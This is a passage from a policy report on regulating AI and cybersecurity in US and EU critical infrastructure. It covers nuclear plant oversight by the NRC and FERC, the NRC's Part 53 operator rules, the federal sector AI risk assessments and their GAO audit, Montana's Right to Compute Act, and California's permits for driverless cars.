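| January 2008 to March 2009 (14 months) | Exempt from the grid standards, and outside the NRC's planned rule as its staff understood it |
| March 2009 to November 2010 (20 months) | Under the grid standards on paper, but with no compliance date yet in force |
| From November 2010 | Under the NRC's rule, which plants carried out in stages |
| 2017 to early 2021 | NRC inspectors check that plants have carried out the full programme |

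The NRC finished checking the full programmes about 12 years after it issued the rule. The inspection dates come from the NRC's *Joint Plant Operations, Radiation Protection & Fire Protection and Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2023), the transcript of a meeting at which NRC staff briefed the agency's reactor safety advisers.

On paper, the period when both regulators had jurisdiction lasted longer than the period when neither did, the opposite of what research on shared jurisdiction suggests. But the overlap never made a plant do the same work twice, because the grid standards were not yet enforceable at nuclear plants. In practice, no one enforced a mandatory cybersecurity standard for the disputed equipment for almost three years.

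The regulators found the gap themselves, without an accident or a public complaint. This counts somewhat against the expectation that gaps persist until outsiders apply pressure. Their timing was also lucky, because both were working on cybersecurity rules in 2008 and their staff met to compare them.

The cost is unknown, as is the amount operators saved by avoiding a second regulator. American Electric Power, a utility, predicted higher costs without a matching gain in reliability, but FERC cited no figures in Order 706-B from the utility or anyone else. The visible expense was staff time for work that included several rounds of FERC orders, the workshops and a survey of an industry with 104 reactors.

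### Which step closed the gap

Order 706-B probably did the most to get the NRC to widen its rule. The disputed equipment had previously had no regulator, but the order put it under NERC unless the agencies agreed otherwise. Operators who wanted to deal only with the NRC therefore had to persuade it to accept more responsibility, as Fertel did in his letter. The NRC might have widened its rule anyway, but it already knew about the problem when it approved the narrower version in December 2008.

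The survey produced a list for the regulators to work from, but it was weak evidence about the equipment. The companies surveyed had already said they wanted the NRC as their only regulator, and their answers led to that result.

The memorandum between the NRC and NERC mattered least. It described a division of inspections that, 11 months later, no longer applied to any balance-of-plant equipment. They had also agreed that the NRC's rule did not govern power continuity systems that could not affect safety, but the NRC avoided this limit by interpreting more broadly what could affect safety. The memorandum gave the staff a way to exchange information, but the dispute ended only when the NRC's commissioners used their own legal power.

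### Coordination since 2010

The 2015 *Memorandum of Agreement* between the NRC and FERC commits them to share information on threats and coordinate their work on nuclear cybersecurity. It leaves the NRC responsible for components that affect both radiological safety and the reactor's power level. It also retains FERC's finding that the grid standards apply to parts of a nuclear plant. Those standards could still arguably apply to any device found to have no connection to nuclear safety.

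Keeping the NRC's requirements up to date has been harder than dividing the equipment between the regulators. In November 2012 NERC adopted a graded approach, under which the required protection depends on how badly the grid would suffer if a system were compromised. The NRC did not approve matching guidance for nuclear plants until 2022. Dan Warner, of the NRC's cybersecurity branch, said the aim was to give nuclear plants at least the protection that FERC requires at similar non-nuclear plants. His colleagues consulted FERC's reliability office during the review, so the NRC still needed grid expertise even though it had sole responsibility.

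The delay may have created unnecessary work for operators rather than left nuclear plants less secure. Dale Peterson (2010), a specialist in industrial cybersecurity, found that the NRC's guidance closed a loophole in the grid standards that had led many utilities to disconnect equipment so it would not count as critical. In 2023 Warner said nuclear plants exceeded the requirements for equipment with a low impact on the grid.

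By then the NRC was also following changes more closely. When NERC added a requirement to control suppliers' remote access to low-impact sites, NRC staff compared it with their own guidance. They found that nuclear plants already had to isolate this equipment from outside networks, so they changed nothing.

It is hard to judge whether the settlement made the plants safer from attack. Plants reported no cyberattacks under the NRC's reporting rule between 2015 and the 2023 meeting, but no comparable group of nuclear plants stayed under the grid standards.

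### How far the case applies to AI

AI that controls a nuclear plant's turbine would also matter to both regulators. A bad command could cut the plant's power to the grid and trip the reactor at the same time, so one careful study of how the controller could fail might serve both regulators. They would still need to check that the study covered failures that affect only the grid.

The survey would be much harder to repeat for AI models. A pump controller has a fixed location and connections that engineers can trace, but an AI model may run on a server elsewhere, advise staff as well as send commands, and serve several plants. NERC treats a system as more serious if it could remove at least 1,500 megawatts from the grid within 15 minutes, and no single US reactor is that large. But if three 1,000-megawatt reactors used the same faulty model, they could trip together and remove 3,000 megawatts.

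A list of AI systems could also go out of date after one update. Cybersecurity has a similar problem. José March-Leuba, one of the NRC's advisers, complained at the 2023 meeting that threats change hourly, and recalled that hackers had attacked a casino through the thermometer in its aquarium. The thermometer's job stayed the same, though, whereas a supplier could retrain an AI model that only recommends maintenance and then connect it to the pumps, which would change what it can damage and which regulator needs to examine it.

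FERC's default rule is easier to apply to AI because it does not depend on a complete list. A legislature could keep every AI system under the general law until a sector regulator accepts responsibility for it. The EU did not do this when it moved machinery out of Section A.

Such a default requires a binding general law. FERC could impose the default because Congress had given it power over every owner, operator and user of the bulk power system. The United States has no equivalent law for AI, so if the NRC's existing rules don't cover a risk from AI in a reactor, there is no AI authority to address it.

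## The US nuclear regulator applies its existing rules to AI

The United States has no general AI law and leaves AI in its reactors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency examines AI only when a company uses it for something the NRC already regulates, such as running a reactor. The dispute over cybersecurity left the NRC responsible for nearly all the digital equipment in a plant, so the harder question is how it should judge software that learned its behaviour from data.

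The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" on its web pages, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the new term refers to the same technology.

### What AI does at reactors today

There is no public record of a commercial reactor using AI in a safety function, such as deciding when to shut down or starting the emergency cooling. The communications analyst Steve Saunders counts four US reactors that use AI in live operation in *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece for Fierce Network. Two belong to Constellation Energy, which uses AI to predict maintenance needs, plan fuel use and monitor temperatures in the core. The others belong to the utility PG&E and to Purdue University, whose small reactor is for teaching and research. Temperature monitoring is the closest of these uses to a safety function, because operators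 might act on a wrong reading, but Saunders does not report that any of this software can move a control rod or start a pump.

Companies described similar uses at an NRC workshop, as Lamb recorded in *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. The reactor developer X-energy uses machine learning to forecast equipment health, and Blue Wave AI Labs sells tools for managing reactor cores. An association of reactor owners also discussed using AI to limit the effects of accidents, which would be much closer to a safety function.

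AI that only advises people can still affect safety. Analysts check data for cracks around the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, which takes about 90 minutes per tube, according to EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute. AI could direct analysts to the parts of the data that need attention, but if it missed a crack, they might never look at that part.

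An operator can often install AI tools in its plant without asking the NRC first. Section 50.59 of the agency's rules lets an operator change its plant without a licence amendment if the change meets several conditions, including that it raises the likelihood of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. The operator makes this judgement and records it, and inspectors can check it later. Software that schedules maintenance would probably meet the conditions, while AI in the system that shuts down the reactor would almost certainly need approval. The operator therefore makes the first decision about how much scrutiny its AI receives, much as a supplier does under the EU's AI Act.

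### The search for gaps in the rules

In June 2023 the NRC began a review of whether its rules were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit in Texas, carried out the review, and the NRC published the result in October 2024 as *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*. The review covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. Regulations are binding, while a guide describes one way of meeting them that NRC staff will accept.

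According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the reviewers checked whether a company could use AI for the work each guide covered, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave staff enough help to evaluate it. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most 14% of the total, and sorted them into eight categories. Most are gaps in advice. The NRC still has power over the equipment, but its staff may have no agreed method of examining it.

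Many of the 71 guides are based on the assumption that a person will perform a task, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve. The largest category covers periodic testing and monitoring, where technicians do most of the work. The binding regulations cause fewer problems because most of them require an action without specifying that a human must do it. Replacing a technician with software would therefore be quite easy legally, but the guides would not help a reviewer judge whether the software did the job as well.

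Another category covers the tests a plant must pass before it starts operating. The guides list systems to test and may omit AI. Adding AI to the lists would not be enough, because a learned controller could pass every test and still fail on a combination of readings that no test included. The institute recommended guidance on testing for rare events.

The guides on safety software were adequate for AI in what they covered, but they needed additions because machine learning depends on data, and a reviewer has to know whether the data represent the full range of plant conditions. The institute also wanted AI systems to detect inputs that differ greatly from the training data, and to catch strange outputs before an error spreads.

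If AI normally handles a set of controls, it is unclear whether operators should keep practising with them, or whether the system needs a switch for handing control back. Dropping those controls from training would be risky, because operators who take over only in emergencies would get little practice from their daily work.

Some guides cover keeping the control room habitable, with clean air and low radiation. A fully autonomous plant might need that guidance only to protect equipment.

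#### Rules that require physics

The reviewers found only two areas where the regulations themselves restrict the use of AI for calculations. One is modelling the emergency core cooling system, which injects water if a pipe breaks. The other is fracture toughness, which is how well the reactor vessel's steel resists cracking after years of radiation. In both areas the regulations call for models based on physics.

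For example, the long-standing rule on emergency cooling limits the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). One accepted method prescribes equations for the heat the fuel still produces after shutdown and the heat from steam reacting with the metal. A neural network trained on thousands of simulations could estimate the peak temperature almost instantly, but it would not contain those equations, so the estimate alone would not satisfy the rule.

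These rules restrict the calculations used to show that a plant is safe, and barely address the software that runs it. They would not prevent a cooling pump from being controlled by machine learning, even though engineers may have no time to correct the pump if the controller makes an error, whereas they do have time to check a calculation.

### Whether the existing framework is sufficient

The NRC concluded that its framework is "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who leads its AI planning, said at an event in February 2025 that the regulations were flexible enough, but that verifying whether people can explain and interpret an AI system was more complicated (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

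Saunders thinks the agency contradicts itself by considering its rules sufficient while admitting that it has none for AI. He quotes an unnamed former head of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, who called it dangerous to dismiss the risks of unregulated AI in nuclear plants.

The NRC can regulate AI without AI-specific rules, so "unregulated" is the wrong word. A rule that a safety system must work applies to a neural network even if the rule doesn't mention neural networks, and the NRC can refuse a licence or shut down a plant. Saunders also contrasts the United States with other nuclear countries but does not name one that has AI-specific rules.

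His point about the lack of detail is stronger, and NRC staff partly agree with it. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis told a September 2025 workshop that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. His group had compared nine options, and its four least preferred included making no changes and starting a new rulemaking. It favoured guidance documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a universal regulatory guide for AI, and recommended that each subject area choose the kind that suited it.

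There is a good reason to work by subject. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) pointed out that different regulations may apply depending on whether a plant uses AI to train staff, set maintenance intervals or determine its operating limits. But the same questions about training data and rare events will come up in every subject area. The Southwest Research Institute had recommended general guides on these questions, which would save inspectors and cybersecurity reviewers from answering them separately.

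The NRC's conclusion is convincing about its legal powers but much less so about the evidence it would accept. Europe's aviation regulator has at least drafted an explanation of how a manufacturer should show that its training data cover the operating conditions. In November 2026 the NRC still referred only to "potential updates" to guidance in the overview of its AI work. The first application to use AI in a safety function will test the framework better than the number of guides does. If staff can decide that application without inventing acceptance criteria as they go, the critics will have been largely wrong.

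### Reactor operators and Part 53

Under US rules, only operators licensed by the NRC and supervised trainees may use the controls at a conventional nuclear plant, meaning the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or chain reaction. Software cannot hold an operator's licence because applicants must be individuals and pass a medical examination. The rules do not forbid automatic control, though. Reactors have long had systems that shut them down without human action, and some can adjust their control rods automatically while a licensed operator supervises.

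Part 53, a new set of rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, loosens this link for some plants. It is optional, so companies can still use the older licensing routes. Congress asked for it in 2019 because the older rules were written for large water-cooled reactors. NRC (2026) described Part 53 as the first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989.

Part 53 creates a class called self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which must be able to limit the effects of an accident without any human action. A small reactor might qualify if its chain reaction slows as the fuel heats up and the remaining heat escapes through the vessel walls. The rule also requires that no credible human error could disable the safety features (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026).

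The people who run these plants are called generally licensed reactor operators. They do not apply to the NRC individually, because the regulation itself licenses anyone the plant employs in that role who follows the regulation's conditions.

| | Conventional plant | Self-reliant plant under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator | The regulation licenses qualifying employees |
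| Examination | The operator must pass an NRC examination | The plant examines operators under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Crew | Two senior operators and two operators per shift for one running reactor | Enough staff to monitor the reactor continuously |
| Location | In the control room | Possibly remote, with the ability to shut down the reactor immediately |

Pillsbury, a law firm, compares these operators to airline pilots who qualify on a type of aircraft, and expects their licence to cover any plant of the same design. The rule's text limits the licence to the facilities where the operator works, though a company with ten identical reactors could still employ one person at all ten. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* supports the change because complying with rules for large plants can make up most of the cost of a smaller, more autonomous one.

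Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that generally licensed operators are not expected to have significant safety roles. That is reasonable if the reactor protects itself without their help. It also makes the NRC's original design assessment more important, because the agency will not rely on an operator to correct a mistake in it.

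#### What Part 53 means for an AI controller

Part 53 has no separate rules for AI. It defines automation as a device or system that fully or partly performs a function or task, which covers both a simple relay and a neural network. According to the federal regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile (2026), an applicant must describe which safety functions it assigns to people, to automation and to the reactor's physical properties. A company could therefore propose AI for a safety function, and the NRC would have to assess it. Those provisions don't require the company to show that the training data were representative.

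The test for a self-reliant plant focuses on human error. Other parts of the rule require companies to analyse equipment malfunctions and, for many kinds of event, prohibit them from relying on a single engineered feature. The NRC therefore has grounds to ask whether an AI controller could disable a safety feature. But software and people make different mistakes, so protections against a tired operator's errors might not stop a rapid series of commands that no person would give.

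Part 53 allows the most automation in load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about electricity demand. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), an operator, an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits or an automated control system must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. During load following, the rule also lifts a requirement that a licensed person monitor the plant while other equipment changes the reactor's power.

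A learned controller could receive a request from the grid for more power and decide alone whether meeting it was safe. In a self-reliant plant, someone would still monitor the reactor and could shut it down, but would not have to approve the change. The NRC would need to know how often the controller accepts requests it should refuse. A separate protection system with fixed limits would make the controller's errors less dangerous.

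### Preparing for AI while licensing faster

On 5 September 2024, the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a paper on principles for AI. The paper sorts uses of AI into broad categories and builds on existing safety engineering. It recommends continuous monitoring, a modular approach, sound data and clear documentation, according to the news site MeriTalk.

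The paper sets no requirements, and the regulators may still reach different decisions. CNSC, ONR and NRC noted that each has analyzed new technologies on its own in the past. They also called the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow pace of change. Frequent model updates would be hard to fit into a process that reviews each important change before a plant adopts it.

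Since then, NRC staff have worked with two national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia, on a trial safety analysis of machine learning that monitors equipment. The NRC's September 2025 workshop agenda lists the analysis, and Dennis expected the resulting report to give reviewers options for evaluating a variety of uses. This is probably the agency's most useful project for judging real systems. A newer collaboration with France and Germany concerns software that helps regulators analyse written incident reports, so it will help them less in examining a controller.

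Industry has asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses of AI together before a formal application. The Southwest Research Institute recommended a pilot programme. Both would give NRC staff practical experience, but reviewers who had helped a company develop its evidence would need some independence from that company when they later judged its application.

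It is hard to tell how many people at the NRC could examine an AI controller. The agency's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025) sets goals for training staff and building a pipeline of AI talent. But it mainly covers employees' use of AI for tasks such as drafting documents and preparing inspections, and it acknowledges that the agency had no dedicated funding for AI research and development. Federal agencies had to publish plans for their own use of AI, and using a chatbot to summarise an application does not teach an engineer to test a neural network, so the plan is weak evidence of the NRC's ability to regulate AI.

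The agency has to work faster. An executive order of May 2025 gave it 18 months to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a route for very small reactors that could lead to an operating licence 6 to 12 months after the agency accepts an application. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The agency has also proposed a wider, 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

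Short deadlines make the lack of guidance a bigger problem. If staff have to decide during a review how much training data is enough, they will have less time to examine the data. Companies may respond by getting a reactor licensed with conventional controls and adding AI later. At that stage, the operator makes the first judgement about whether a change needs approval. This could be safer if the plant gathers operating data in the meantime, but it would move some decisions about AI out of the main licensing review.

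A rule from October 2026 may help applicants provide safety evidence. It lets them use test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, while the NRC evaluates the safety of the commercial plant independently (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026). A demonstration reactor with a learned controller could supply data that no simulation can. However, if the NRC ran no tests of its own, it could miss the same fault as the department that authorised the reactor.

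### Nuclear plants under the EU AI Act

EU nuclear safety law is based on the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which is separate from the general EU treaty behind the AI Act and takes priority if the two conflict. An EU nuclear plant therefore might not fall under the Act's high-risk category for electricity supply, even though the Act contains no exemption for nuclear power.

EU law outside the Euratom Treaty can apply to nuclear plants. In *Austria v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice applied the ordinary EU rules on state aid to British support for the Hinkley Point C plant because the Euratom Treaty had none. Euratom law has no specific rules on AI either, so the AI Act could apply to a reactor by the same reasoning.

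A better argument for excluding reactors comes from the 2022 directive on critical entities, from which the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure. Under the directive's preamble, electricity generation can include the parts of a nuclear plant used for transmitting electricity, but not the strictly nuclear elements that other treaties and EU laws cover. The Commission takes a similar position in its draft guidelines. The preamble is not binding, but a court could reasonably use it to interpret the directive's articles, because they are broad and do not mention nuclear plants.

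On this reading, AI that controls a reactor's cooling pumps falls outside the electricity category, while AI that protects the transformer connecting the plant to the grid may fall inside it. The turbine is harder to classify because it neither transmits electricity nor belongs to the reactor. In one common design, slightly radioactive steam from the reactor drives the turbine directly, while in another the steam comes from a separate circuit. Two turbine controllers running the same software could therefore fall into different categories. As in the American dispute over cybersecurity, the boundary falls within the balance of plant.

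EU product law is not a reliable second way to bring nuclear AI under the AI Act. The law on pressure equipment, for example, is listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, but it excludes items designed specifically for nuclear use whose failure could release radioactivity.

National nuclear regulators still license the plants and can examine the AI in them, so a European reactor controller would be regulated much like an American one. The European controller would also lack the indirect link to the AI Act that aircraft and trains have, because nuclear safety law is not in Section B.

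## US sector agencies assess AI risks to infrastructure

In October 2023, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was reviewing its own rules, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in every infrastructure sector and report to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). This part of the order gave the agencies no new powers over companies, so it is mainly a test of how much a central department can achieve by coordinating sector agencies.

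### How the assessments worked

Each of the 16 sectors of US critical infrastructure has at least one lead agency, which advises companies and shares information with them but is not always their regulator. The Department of Energy leads on energy. DHS leads on the nuclear sector and shares transport with the Department of Transportation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors but is not one of the nine lead agencies, so it was not responsible for assessing AI in reactors.

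The agencies had 90 days, until 29 January 2024, to complete their first assessments, and were supposed to repeat them every year. After the 90 days had begun, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, sent them a template with sections for the agency's method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks and the remedies. CISA also sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design or implementation. A grid controller that behaves dangerously without being attacked would belong in the last group.

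The agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for the elections subsector. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO checked each assessment against six activities taken from existing federal guidance on risk and recorded whether the assessment had carried out each one fully, partly or not at all.

### What the auditors found

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Did DHS's 2023 template cover it? |
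|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | Yes |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | Yes |
| Identify potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 of 17 | Partly, without likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | No |
| Identify remedies | 16 of 17 | Yes |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 of 17 | No |

The agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They reported that companies mostly used it to support work that was already partly automated, and they expected more complex uses later.

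Only one assessment estimated how likely any risk was. Risk level combines probability and harm, so without a likelihood an agency cannot calculate it or tell which of two risks is greater. In a hypothetical case, a forecasting model makes ten errors a year that cost $10,000 each, and a grid controller causes a $500 million blackout once a century. The expected annual loss is $100,000 for the forecaster and $5 million for the controller. If the blackout happened only once in 10,000 years, the controller's expected annual loss would fall to $50,000, half the forecaster's.

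The remedies included backup systems and kill switches. Seven assessments partly matched their remedies to risks, and ten did not match them at all. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without naming any.

The GAO did not publish scores for individual sectors because the assessments may contain sensitive information. But its totals show that the assessments for energy, nuclear power and transport all identified uses of AI, and that none fully evaluated the level of risk or fully matched remedies to risks. Only one of the 17 assessments gave likelihoods, so at least two of these three did not.

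The scores measure how complete the assessments were and say little about their accuracy. An agency could have scored better by adding guessed percentages.

### Why the assessments fell short

Dave Hinchman, who led the audit, said in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024) that agencies consistently blamed the gaps in their assessments on the deadline and the difficulty of finding out how companies use AI. That difficulty cannot explain much, because identifying uses of AI was the only activity that agencies completed in all 17 assessments.

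Nearly all the agencies left out the same things, which suggests that the 90-day deadline was not the main problem, though it probably weakened the assessments somewhat. Agencies that were mainly short of time would probably have left out different things. One agency also estimated likelihood within the deadline.

The template explains the results much better. Most agencies said they followed it, and they generally did the activities it covered and omitted the others. The omitted activities may also have been the hardest. Difficulty is a reasonable explanation for omitting likelihood, because CISA officials said there was little historical data on AI failures in infrastructure. It is a weaker explanation for not matching remedies to risks, which requires no data. An agency doesn't need to know how often controllers stop obeying commands to write that a kill switch is meant for that failure.

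It is harder to tell whether the agencies lacked expertise. They did not say they did, but they had little reason to volunteer it, and the auditors did not examine their staff. Federal guidance from 2012 already gave a general method for combining likelihood and harm, but it is unknown whether anyone at these agencies could have applied it to a voltage controller that uses machine learning.

The evidence therefore suggests that the weak template was the main cause and that the deadline made the problem worse. Central coordination also had a drawback. Because the agencies worked from one template, an omission by DHS caused the same failure across 16 sectors.

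### What happened after the audit

CISA had already revised the template in August 2024. The new version covered matching remedies to uses of AI but still did not fully cover likelihood. The GAO recommended that DHS fix this quickly, and DHS agreed to do so by 31 March 2025.

The second round of assessments would have been a good test of whether the template was the main cause. If it was, agencies should have started matching remedies to risks while still leaving out likelihood. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the assessments were due, and the GAO has not published scores for a second round.

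In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy, including a 2024 national security memorandum on the lead agencies' work. DHS told the GAO that it could not develop any sector assessments until the review ended. In July 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS expected to complete it by 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned.

Most agencies followed the template before any audit, which partly contradicts studies of shared jurisdiction suggesting that central guidance would change little unless someone checked whether agencies followed it. The later audit did not keep the work going after a change of president. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on AI continued through the same period, probably in part because a statute requires it to license reactors.

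### Rules on reporting cyberattacks

The federal government has also spent several years trying to reduce duplication in the rules on reporting cyberattacks. Congress created a council of agencies for this purpose in 2022. According to Insurance Journal (2023), more than 30 agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took part, and the council's chairman called the existing requirements "too much of a patchwork".

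In September 2023, DHS counted 52 federal cyber incident reporting requirements, of which 45 were in force and the rest proposed, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 regulations from 27 agencies in force in June 2026. There is no sign of a reduction, but the small increase may come from a different way of counting, because GAO searched for keywords and made some judgement calls.

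Transport has 11 of the 48 regulations, energy has two and nuclear power has one. The GAO calls such rules "potentially duplicative" because they require the same type of report. This is evidence of overlap at most, since a port and a railway can each have a reporting rule without either company duplicating work. The GAO also lists seven transport rules that require cybersecurity plans or similar documents. Hardly any company could be subject to all seven, because they include rules for ships, aircraft and pipelines, and one for a single high-speed railway in Texas.

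In energy, the two rules are a Department of Energy form for electrical emergencies and a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that a company can already use the department's form for both. This removes some duplicate work, but both rules remain.

Energy companies also have to follow rules written for other sectors or for companies in general, such as those for pipelines and for publicly traded firms. At a GAO panel in July 2026, the two energy representatives named eight regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting. The panel is weak evidence about the typical company, because it had only two energy representatives and the GAO chose participants from organisations that had already commented on these rules.

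#### Slow progress

The council's work led to eight recommendations in 2023, including a common definition of a reportable incident and common deadlines. By May 2026 DHS had not reported any progress on them. The review of infrastructure policy also paused this work, and a separate forum of regulators has been inactive since late 2024.

CISA is preparing a reporting rule that covers all 16 sectors. Companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House a year later. The rule was still awaiting approval on 10 November 2026.

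Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA incident reporting rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA has proposed accepting a report that a company already files with another agency if it is similar enough. If few agencies agree to this, the new rule will give companies another report to file. Congress could instead write a single reporting framework into law, an option in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*.

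The delay is some evidence against Marisam's view that agencies usually avoid duplication. Industry has complained for years, yet no agency has deferred to another on a large scale. However, his account allows for duplication where statutes require several agencies to act, and nobody has measured how much of this overlap makes companies repeat work.

The 48 reporting rules may miss some AI failures because most of the rules cover attacks and security breaches. For example, a learned controller might disconnect a power line during an ice storm because its training data included no ice storms. That failure involves no attacker and probably wouldn't count as a cyber incident. The Department of Energy's form also covers large power disturbances from other causes, but a smaller failure or a near miss could go unreported.

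### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

States can impose their own duties on companies that use AI. Montana's governor signed a law on AI in critical infrastructure on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Most of that law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), restricts government. State and local authorities may limit the lawful use of computers only when demonstrably necessary for a compelling public interest.

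The act also gives companies one duty. If a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls an infrastructure facility, the company using it must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency.

The original bill was much stricter. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that it required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) also required companies to test every year whether they could run the facility without the AI. Legislators removed both requirements.

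The remaining duty is weak. A company writes the policy after it starts using the system, and the act sets no deadline. The act does not require the company to send the policy to anyone, and it names no enforcer or penalty. A water company could use AI to run its pumps for years, and no one might ask for the policy until there was an accident.

The act also leaves unclear which systems are critical. It covers AI that makes a "consequential decision", or is a substantial factor in one, but does not define the phrase. In Colorado's 2024 AI law, the phrase meant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. That meaning would exclude nearly all the software that runs pumps and power lines, and the section on infrastructure would have almost no effect. A court would therefore probably choose a broader reading.

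#### Federal plans count as compliance

Under the act, a company can satisfy the Montana duty with a plan it prepares under federal requirements. This is a simple way to avoid duplication, but unlike the EU's rule on equivalent duties, it includes no test of whether the federal plan protects people equally well.

Montana's act does not require the federal plan to cover AI. An electricity company could argue that its mandatory cybersecurity plan is enough, even if that plan doesn't cover retraining a model or testing it in unusual weather. If a court agreed, a rule meant to prevent duplicate paperwork would let the company avoid planning for either.

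### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one (preemption), but it has not done so for AI in general. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed each federal attempt to override these laws since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

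In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in the House of Representatives. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. In exchange, leading AI developers would have to undergo audits twice a year. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

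Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith and two co-authors expect the mixture of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

Montana's duty would probably survive the June draft, because it applies to companies that use AI and the draft is about developing it. A broader federal law could remove such state duties without replacing them. Losing them would have little effect on reactors, since federal law already prevents states from regulating nuclear safety. The effect would be greater on local electricity networks and waterworks, where states do much of the regulating and a federal regulator might have no power to examine the AI.

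## Driverless cars in California

Montana requires companies to write a risk policy for AI that controls infrastructure, but no official has to read it. California requires companies to get a permit before a driverless car may use public roads, and the state can restrict or suspend that permit immediately. Several other authorities also have some power over the cars. The cars are autonomous control systems in daily public use, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest fleet, with 4,488 vehicles nationwide (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

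### Who controls what

| Authority | What it oversees | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle safety nationwide | Sets standards, investigates defects, oversees recalls |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Testing and deployment on the state's roads | Grants, restricts and suspends permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Passenger services | Authorises services, fines companies |
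| Police and emergency services | Traffic law and emergency scenes | Cite companies, order cars out of an area |
| Cities | Local streets and kerbs | Very little power over driverless cars |

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards, whereas in the EU an authority has to approve them first. No federal standard covers how well software must drive. A company therefore needs no federal permission to start a driverless service if it puts its software in cars with ordinary steering wheels and brakes. NHTSA mostly examines the driving afterwards, using crash reports it has required companies to file since 2021.

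The DMV decides whether driverless cars may drive in California. Under rules it approved in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that cars need 50,000 miles of testing in each phase. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

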